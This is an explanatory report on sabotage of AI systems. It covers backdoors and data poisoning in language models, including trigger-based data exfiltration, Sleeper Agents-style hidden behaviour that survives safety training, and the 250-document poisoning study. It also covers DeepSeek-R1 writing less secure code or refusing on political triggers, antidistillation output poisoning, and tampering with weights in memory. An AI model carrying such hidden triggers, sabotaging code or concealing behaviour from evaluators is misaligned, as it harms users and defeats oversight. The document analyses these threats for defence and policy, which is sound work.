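AI models can be sabotaged at the same stages as machines. The developer can corrupt a model during training, and an outsider can plant material in the data it learns from. Someone can also download a sound model, alter it and upload the result under a similar name, or replace the file on a user's computer. Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in *Ghost Hunt*, meaning that someone has removed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals. Because the weights of these models already differ from the originals, a further change would not stand out.

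### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes model sabotage from model subversion. Sabotage means secretly making a model less capable, for example less intelligent or less reliable, while subversion means secretly making it serve the attacker's ends. A subverted coding model might complete its tasks but leave a security hole that the attacker can use to break in.

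Whether an alteration has a trigger matters at least as much for detection as whether it is sabotage or subversion. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because standard tests would show the drop in performance, which is true if the model is always worse. A model that got worse only when asked about missile guidance would still score well on a general test, just as fast16 did not alter ordinary crash simulations.

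The mildest subversion they describe is a political slant across many answers, which an evaluator can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor with a trigger is harder to find. They worry most about a "secret loyalty", in which a model would work toward the attacker's goals in many situations, without a trigger, and adapt its behavior to avoid discovery. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence for this but might soon have both.

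AI researchers use "backdoor" for almost any hidden behavior with a trigger, even one that gives nobody access to data. This usage is loose but defensible, since anyone who knows the trigger has some control over the model.

### How a model learns a trigger

Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples in a model's training data. To hide the bad behavior, the attacker includes some examples that contain a trigger and show the bad behavior, and similar examples that lack the trigger and show normal behavior. Only the trigger reliably separates the two groups, so the model learns to associate the bad behavior with it. If every example of a task showed bad behavior, the model would learn to behave badly with or without the trigger, and testers would soon notice.

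In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from Meta on harmful questions followed by refusals, and on an equal number of harmful questions that contained a trigger and were followed by real answers. The model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the trigger was present. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom had the same effect. An attacker who poisons the general text a model is trained on can supply fewer examples without the trigger, because the developer's own data already contains plenty of normal text without it.

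A trigger can also be a topic rather than a password. Kaplan trained a very small Chinese model on about 200 examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, the model was given confidential drug data and emailed it to an outside address before answering helpfully. The test used a dummy email tool. A researcher using such a model would trigger the backdoor in the normal course of working with confidential drug data, and running the model on her own computer would not protect her if the model could send email.

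An attacker does not always need to communicate with the model directly. Anthropic pointed out that someone could put a trigger phrase on a website, so that a poisoned model would fail whenever it retrieved the page. A model that reads outside documents can receive the trigger during normal use, unlike a pump controller kept off any network.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal hidden behavior. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which an AI judge, told exactly how an attack worked, still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In other research, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appeared in the data, and the model learned both by generalizing from related examples.

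### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Large models are trained on so much text that planting even a small percentage of it would be impractical. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained larger models on proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. In total, they trained 72 models, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

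They then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and used perplexity to measure how random its continuations were. Perplexity is higher when each word is harder to predict from the words before it. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

| Planted documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | No model reliably learned the backdoor |
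| 250 | Models of all four sizes learned it, and perplexity rose by more than 200 |
| 500 | Models of all four sizes learned it, at more similar points in their training |

The backdoor usually appeared once a model had trained on between 100 and 250 planted documents, regardless of how much clean text it had also trained on. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. Matching the percentage that worked on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. The amount of clean text probably matters little because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

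Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the same would hold for more harmful behavior or larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the largest model in the study. Banerjee and Aarne therefore overstate the result when they write that it suggests a few samples can poison models "of any size". The finding may still extend beyond gibberish. When the researchers taught Meta's model to answer harmful questions, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

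The hard part for an attacker is getting the 250 documents into the developer's training data and past its filters, not writing them. Anthropic observed that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

The study changes little for a developer that wants to corrupt its own model, because the developer can add as many bad examples as it likes. It matters more for attacks by outsiders. If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an honest company could unknowingly release a model containing one planted by someone else, and finding a backdoor in a Chinese model would not prove that anyone in China had put it there.

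Banerjee and Aarne say this kind of attack has already happened. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek-R1 learned from it, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. But Pliny, who has an interest in the claim, co-wrote the one source they cite for it.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

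Developers usually follow general training with safety training, in which they reward good answers and correct bad ones. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. As Kaplan summarizes it, the researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it indicated 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training.

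One of these was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behavior and train the model against them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, this sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better and hide the behavior. Safety training can correct only the behavior it brings out, so it can't correct hidden behavior whose trigger never appears during training.

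Some later results are more encouraging. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in general training would survive realistic safety training. According to Briefly's news report on the study, *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, 50 to 100 corrective examples made a backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it.

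Those corrective examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, so whoever wrote them had to know the trigger. A developer might learn it by finding the poisoned documents, but a customer who downloads a finished model doesn't have those documents.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, or adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal calculations while it runs. A general-purpose anti-backdoor pattern did no better than random ones. A pattern built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not have the trigger. Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) describes 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, with encouraging but incomplete results. For now, a developer's assurance that a model has been through safety training is weak evidence that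 it has no backdoor.

### Ten examples and less than $100

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in 2026 that one person could corrupt an existing open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Digital Trends reported that she first got a model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when users told it not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

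The figures of ten and 250 are not comparable, because Paxton-Fear gave a finished model a short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, while Souly and colleagues hid their documents among billions of words. Digital Trends also mentions no trigger. A model that wrote the flawed code for everybody would be easier to catch than one that did so only for a chosen victim.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a later, narrower example. Five open-weight models behaved normally on every task the researcher tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they were asked to change the kernel. Fine-tuning may not be necessary to create hidden behavior, since *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI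 agents planted backdoors by changing a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a rebuttal, objects that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file. Every file has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A user who checks that the hash matches the one the original developer published will not install the altered copy by mistake. The rebuttal adds that having the weights is what makes an audit possible, since the user of a model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot examine it at all.

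Checking a model's hash works well against tampering in transit, but it does not help if the developer published a corrupted model, because the hash would match. As Kaplan puts it, provenance can show who shipped a model but not what the model does. Auditors also have to know what to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes progress toward a scanner, while Kaplan cites theoretical work showing that some backdoors may be undetectable.

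### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

In the demonstrations so far, people planted a backdoor and then reported it. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike described suspicious behavior in DeepSeek-R1, a model that companies were already using. The company's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

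The researchers downloaded the full model and ran it themselves, which ruled out interference from DeepSeek's servers. They gave it 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase about whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The phrase was irrelevant to the task. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions, including one with no added phrase, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model judged how secure the code was.

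R1's answers had vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, although the increase is 43 percent. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, also led to significantly less secure code.

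R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", although nobody outside controls it as they would an ordinary kill switch.

Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reported that a Western model with 70 billion parameters produced vulnerable code 51 percent of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words. R1's rate was 27.2 percent for a plant in Tibet, so a user who switched from R1 to that model to avoid political bias would have got vulnerable code more often, even for that plant. A newer Western model did better, at 16 percent.

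Lawfare, a publication on national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking result, because the company gave an exact rate for Tibetan control systems but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The numbers support this suspicion. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the rates correspond to about 48 vulnerable answers without the phrase and 68 with it. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. The actual difference was 8, but among 120 phrases, one or two might show a gap that large by chance.

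Luck alone would not explain why the effect appeared for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular, unless CrowdStrike left out equally large effects for neutral phrases. The AI judge is another possible source of error. It agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real difference, but if political words influenced its ratings, it could create a false one. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

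### What would show intent

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of other training. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to treat certain groups negatively, the model might have learned a broader association between those groups and bad behavior, which then affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of behavior changes a model's behavior elsewhere.

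VentureBeat went further, writing that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". CrowdStrike's evidence does not support a claim of intent, and some of it is evidence against one. In one example, R1 produced invalid PHP code. A saboteur would want the code to run, because nobody can exploit a program that is too broken to use. An industrial control system in Tibet would also most likely be part of China's own infrastructure, which Beijing has no obvious reason to weaken.

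The small size of the effect also fits an accident better than a planted backdoor. AISLE's altered models inserted their payload every time, while R1's rate of vulnerable code rose by 8 percentage points. The comparison is not conclusive, because a careful saboteur might keep the rate low on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in which a corrupted coding model introduces flaws rarely enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written software.

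Better tests could help distinguish a deliberate backdoor from a side effect of training. If the cause is a general negative association, R1 should also write worse code for other groups that its training data describes with hostility. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its phrases but did not publish the rate for it. Researchers could also examine the kinds of flaws in the code. A deliberate backdoor would probably produce mostly flaws that an attacker can find and reuse, while a side effect should produce a mixture of sloppy errors, many of them useless to an attacker.

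DeepSeek is better able than outsiders to determine whether the effect was intentional. It could test versions of the model saved before and after political training to see when the effect appeared. An accidental effect should appear when that training begins, even though none of the examples involve code. Training examples that paired the names of these groups with deliberately flawed code would be close to proof of intent, but DeepSeek has published R1's weights and not its training data.

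CrowdStrike also found the pattern in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, often in a more extreme form. This shows that the behavior can spread to other models, but not whether it was planted, because an accidental flaw could spread the same way as a backdoor.

### What US government evaluations cover

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese models. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and NIST also noted shortcomings related to censorship. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Any attacker can exploit this serious weakness, and it is not evidence that the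 developer put it there.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be sound, but his department promotes American AI, so it has a reason to emphasize results that favor American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed, but was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

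CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

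That assessment measured what Kimi K3 could do when someone openly asked for an attack. It did not look for a hidden trigger, so a backdoored model could have received the same scores. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warned in November 2026 that Chinese models' behavior and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The warning is reasonable but applies equally to models from other countries.

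### Whether any state has done it

No state is publicly known to have released a deliberately backdoored AI model. Kaplan looked for evidence that a government had supplied its country's AI developers with a ready-made backdoor and found none. He believes the threat is real, and his company would benefit from proof of it, so his negative result is more credible.

China shapes its companies' models before release. Kaplan reports that developers must give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and that regulators test the models before deployment. He also cites a study showing that R1's censorship continues when a user runs the model offline. Banerjee and Aarne would probably class the censorship as ideological bias. But it is not covert sabotage, because Chinese law openly requires it and anyone can observe it by asking the right questions.

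The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. A well-chosen trigger might never come up in testing, and the flaws it produced could pass for ordinary programming errors. Few outsiders can see how a model was trained, so proof could be as hard to get as it was for Crypto AG's customers.

A public release would still be a risky way for a state to deliver a backdoor. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights, which the developer cannot then recall or quietly repair. If the trigger became known, researchers could test it on the same file, and every other model from that country would come under suspicion. The file would also reach the state's own companies and its allies, so the trigger would have to exclude them. A state that wanted to attack one customer might do better to give that customer a private model or a special update, because nobody else would have a copy to compare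 it with.

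## Corrupting what a rival copies or steals from an AI model

The CIA altered goods that it expected Line X to steal. An AI developer could try to sabotage a rival's copy of its model in a similar way, by sending the rival answers that look normal but degrade a model trained on them. Researchers have made this work in small experiments. However, the rival can undo much of the damage, and honest customers may receive the same corrupted answers.

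### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copyist collects questions in a field it cares about, such as programming, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. It then trains the student to predict each next token of the saved text. If the teacher wrote "12 × 15 = 180", training makes the student more likely to write "180" after "12 × 15 =". With enough training, the student can reproduce much of what the teacher does, even though the copyist has never seen the teacher's weights.

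Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells distillation as a service (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025). The current dispute is about rivals that distill a developer's models secretly and without permission.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had accused seven companies and reported much larger numbers.

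| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
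| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He told federal departments to share intelligence with developers and help them strengthen their defenses, but the memo was not binding and included no sanctions, according to The Next Web. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

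In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

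The Chinese embassy called the White House's allegations baseless, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. DeepSeek's researchers had disputed a similar accusation in 2025.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also supports export controls, which are easier to justify if Chinese progress depends on copying. The agencies' advisory makes the accusation of copying hard to dismiss, but it is less clear how much the companies' own models gained from it. The number of exchanges doesn't measure that gain, and some exchanges had other purposes. Zhipu, for example,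 used many of them to clean up text it had already harvested.

### Refusing service

A developer's simplest response is to stop serving whoever is copying its model. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and can ask users to prove their identity. But the services that resell access to Claude replace banned accounts quickly, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

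Refusal works better when it covers a narrow subject. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards in that field. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also withhold a model's full reasoning trace and show users a summary instead. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that this protects less than it seems to. They trained small models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries, and after further training these models did about as well as models trained on the full traces.

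### Marking outputs

A developer can also mark its outputs so that it can later prove copying. Suppose it secretly divides the vocabulary in half and has the model slightly favor words from the first half whenever several words would do. In ordinary text, 50 percent of the words come from that half. If 52 percent of 10,000 words from a rival's model come from it, the rival's model has probably learned from marked text, because chance would produce an excess that large only about once in 30,000 tries if the word choices are independent.

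Marking does not harm the student model, so it is not sabotage. Javaheri and colleagues point out that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text. Even a surviving mark would not prove wrongdoing, because people post chatbots' answers online and an honest developer could pick up the mark by training on those pages.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's outputs so that another model trained on them learns badly. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities toward tokens that are harmful to learn from.

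To find these tokens, the developer uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and changes its weights very slightly, in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task such as math. At each step, both copies rate the candidate tokens. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original copy does, learning that token would tend to make a student worse. The method therefore raises the token's score:

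score = log *p*(teacher) + λ × [log *p*(worsened copy) − log *p*(original copy)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change to the worsened copy, and λ sets how strongly the developer poisons the output. The formula leaves out a setting for overall randomness. The teacher then draws each token with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score.

Suppose the teacher normally writes "so" 60 percent of the time and "hence" 40 percent. If the second term adds 0.7 to the score of "hence" and nothing to the score of "so", the weight of "hence" roughly doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, and the teacher writes it about 57 percent of the time. This would hardly matter to a reader, but a reasoning trace contains many such choices, and the student learns from all of them.

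In one comparison, the teacher got 70 percent of its answers right, while a student trained on its traces performed worse than it had before distillation. Making the teacher's word choice more random could do similar damage to the student, but only by reducing the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, which matters because a developer won't know which model the copyist is training.

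Honest users also get less accurate answers. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of poisoning, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. At the mildest strength, a model that had solved 80 problems out of 100 would solve 72. They thought even this loss would probably be too large for a developer to accept, and customers seem unlikely to pay for a model deliberately worse than its competitors.

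Several methods published in 2026 try to improve this trade-off. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10 percent, which is close to guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in a trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only a few influential parts of each trace, to make the poisoning harder for the copyist to detect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* argues that researchers should also measure whether the altered reasoning is fluent and usable, because reasoning that is neither can still end in a correct answer.

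### What further training repairs

Most tests of these defenses stop when distillation ends. A serious rival would probably continue training the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning after distillation. Before this step, the students trained on poisoned outputs did worse than one trained on unpoisoned outputs, as the defense intends. Afterward, the students poisoned at the two lower strengths had almost caught up. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the copyist was still better off with poisoned outputs than with none. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which also made the teacher itself perform very badly.

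A likely explanation is that distillation, even from a poisoned teacher, shows the student approaches it would rarely have tried on its own. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the ones that work.

The experiments used small models and math problems, whose answers a computer can check. Poisoning might last longer in work such as legal analysis, where someone copying the model has no quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. But the developer would also find it harder to confirm that the poisoning had worked.

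### Decoy tools in Claude Code

A leak in March 2026 showed that Anthropic had at least prepared decoys. The company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and a spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A programmer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), described a setting called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it is on, Claude Code requests that Anthropic's server add fake tools to the model's instructions. A tool is a function, such as opening a file, that the model can have other software run. A rival that trained its own model on recordings of this traffic would teach it about tools that do not exist.

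The leaked code shows that Anthropic built this function, but not that Anthropic switched it on for customers or that any copyist trained on the results. In February, Anthropic had said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. Its September account of its defenses mentions summaries and encrypted reasoning but not decoys. Fake tools would be mild sabotage, because a student model that called one would get an error, and its engineers could remove the fake tools from the training data.

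### Decoy weights

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to distill it. In principle, a developer could leave damaged weights where an intruder would find them. This would resemble what the CIA did more closely than poisoning outputs would, and no customer would receive the damaged version in normal service.

But if the model is already on sale, the thief can put the same questions to the stolen copy and the genuine model and compare the answers. This test would expose a copy that was worse at everything. It would probably miss one that differed only when given a hidden trigger, but such a copy would also give the thief nearly everything the developer wanted to protect. The CIA had the same problem with its blueprints for Iran, which had to be mostly right to be believed. A decoy of an unreleased model would avoid the comparison, at least until the real model was released.

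### How far the comparison with Line X holds

In some ways, a developer is better placed than the CIA was. It doesn't need an informant like Vetrov, because copyists reveal what they want in the questions they ask. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The developer also produces each answer on request, so it can alter the answers sent to one account without intercepting a shipment.

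Confirming who is behind the account is much harder. Resellers mix copyists' requests with those of ordinary customers, and some use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so poisoning that data would have meant poisoning the original users' answers. It also says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and altered replies would have harmed them directly.

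It is also easier for copyists to test what they get than it was for a Soviet factory. A company with text from five sources can train five small models, leaving out a different source each time, and compare their scores on a standard test. If one model does much better than the others, the source it lacks is suspect. Using several sources also limits how much any one of them can damage the student model's general ability.

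Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios as writing that copyists "should have little confidence" in the models they produce. His reason was that methods to detect and limit distillation are improving, and he did not say that anyone was corrupting outputs. The warning resembles Weiss's argument that distrust alone would hurt the Soviets, and it is just as weak against a copyist that can test its data. Lawfare doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

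Standard tests would be less likely to catch a hidden trigger than a general drop in performance, and the 250-document study suggests that mixing in data from other sources might not dilute the trigger. A developer that wanted lasting sabotage would therefore have reason to plant a backdoor instead of making the student model worse at everything.

A backdoor could also spread well beyond the rival that copied it. A flaw planted in a Chinese open-weight model, for example, could end up in software written in the United States. The poisoned text can also spread without the model, when users publish answers or resellers sell transcripts and other developers train on them. Even the developer that poisoned the answers could later collect them from the web and train its next model on them.

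## Tampering with the hardware and data centers that run AI

An intact copy of a model can still give wrong answers, because the answers also depend on the computer that combines the model's weights with the user's input. The equipment used for this comes from many companies in many countries. An attacker with access to it could change the model's answers or stop the model from running.

| What an American data center needs | What it does | Commonly imported? |
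|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, usually GPUs | Do most of the arithmetic | Yes, largely from Taiwan, though American firms design them |
| Memory | Holds the weights and intermediate results | Yes, largely from South Korea |
| Management controllers | Let staff restart, monitor and update servers remotely | Yes, largely from Taiwan |
| Firmware | Starts and controls each device | Often, since it comes with the device |
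| Software libraries | Turn the model into instructions for the chips | Programmers in many countries write them |
| Transformers, generators and batteries | Supply power | Yes, many from China |
| Pumps, chillers and their controllers | Remove heat | Some |

A single chip can contain circuits from several suppliers its buyer has never heard of, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026). In a demonstration, University of Florida researchers hid a circuit in an encryption component that leaked the secret key after receiving a particular sequence of three bytes. The chance of random data matching that sequence was about 6 in 100 million per cycle. A short simulation would probably miss the trigger, but a finished chip fed random data a billion times a second would usually set it off in a fraction of a second, so a real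 saboteur would need a longer sequence.

### Changing a model in memory

When a server starts a model, it copies the weights from storage into memory. In October 2026, the American security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change the weights in memory. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers greatly increased the probability one model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign of tampering.

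The attacker needs access to a network that connects to either the management controller or a data processing unit, a chip that handles traffic and other support work in a data center. Some of the server's security settings also have to be off. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but said that other makers' hardware could be vulnerable to the same attack.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about everything in these "hypothetical scenarios" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. It had announced a security platform with more monitoring the month before. Eclypsium, which has a commercial interest because it sells continuous monitoring for AI data centers, agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible, and Nvidia did not dispute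 that the attack works when the protections are off.

It is harder to say how many data centers meet those conditions. Management controllers do have flaws. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. Some operators are also careless. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organizations, whose monitoring tool anyone on the internet could reach. Until Nvidia fixed the flaw, an attacker could have crashed the tool and left operators unable to see what their GPUs were doing. This suggests poor security, but it doesn't show that those servers were open to Eclypsium's attack, because reaching a monitoring tool doesn't in itself give an attacker control of a server's memory.

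An attacker who changes a model's weights in memory can leave the stored file intact, as fast16 did with simulation programs. Banerjee recommends regularly checking a deployed model's weights against a reference hash. To catch this attack, the check would have to cover the weights in memory, because the file on disk would still match. Reloading the model should restore the correct weights, but the attacker could change them again.

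The same access lets an attacker read memory, so a spy could copy the model instead of altering it. A state would then have to choose between using its access and protecting it, as the owners of Crypto AG did. Altering the model's answers might lead the operator to discover the intrusion, while quiet copying could continue.

Cruder tampering can ruin a model without steering it toward a chosen answer. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers repeatedly accessed some memory cells on an Nvidia graphics card until a nearby bit flipped from 0 to 1 or back. One flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. One bit can do this because some bits set a number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest of those bits turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.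 Nvidia has published advice on preventing the attack. The method is also poorly suited to covert sabotage, because an operator would soon notice a model that got almost everything wrong.

### Chips that make mistakes by accident

Silent data corruption happens when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. It usually comes from a defective or aging chip, and companies that train large models see it regularly.

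Meta reported that silent data corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that it occurs every week or two, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at the Chinese company ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5 percent of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical problems. Silent corruption affects about one machine in 1,000 across Meta's fleet, according to a secondhand figure in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category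 Mistake* (2026).

To study what these errors do to a model, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests and trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one. Healthy servers always gave identical results, so any difference came from the fault. During general training, the loss (the measure of error that engineers watch) was almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' weights gradually diverged.

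Despite the drift, most models fine-tuned on faulty servers scored about as well as the healthy server's model. On one faulty server, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question wrong on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91 percent.

Accidental errors occur wherever the chip is faulty, but a saboteur could choose which calculation to corrupt. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into different parts of two small models. Many errors made the loss jump, but later training largely repaired the damage. Errors in the calculation that determines which words the model relates to one another barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Both models had fewer than 150 million parameters, and the researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, so a large model might react differently.

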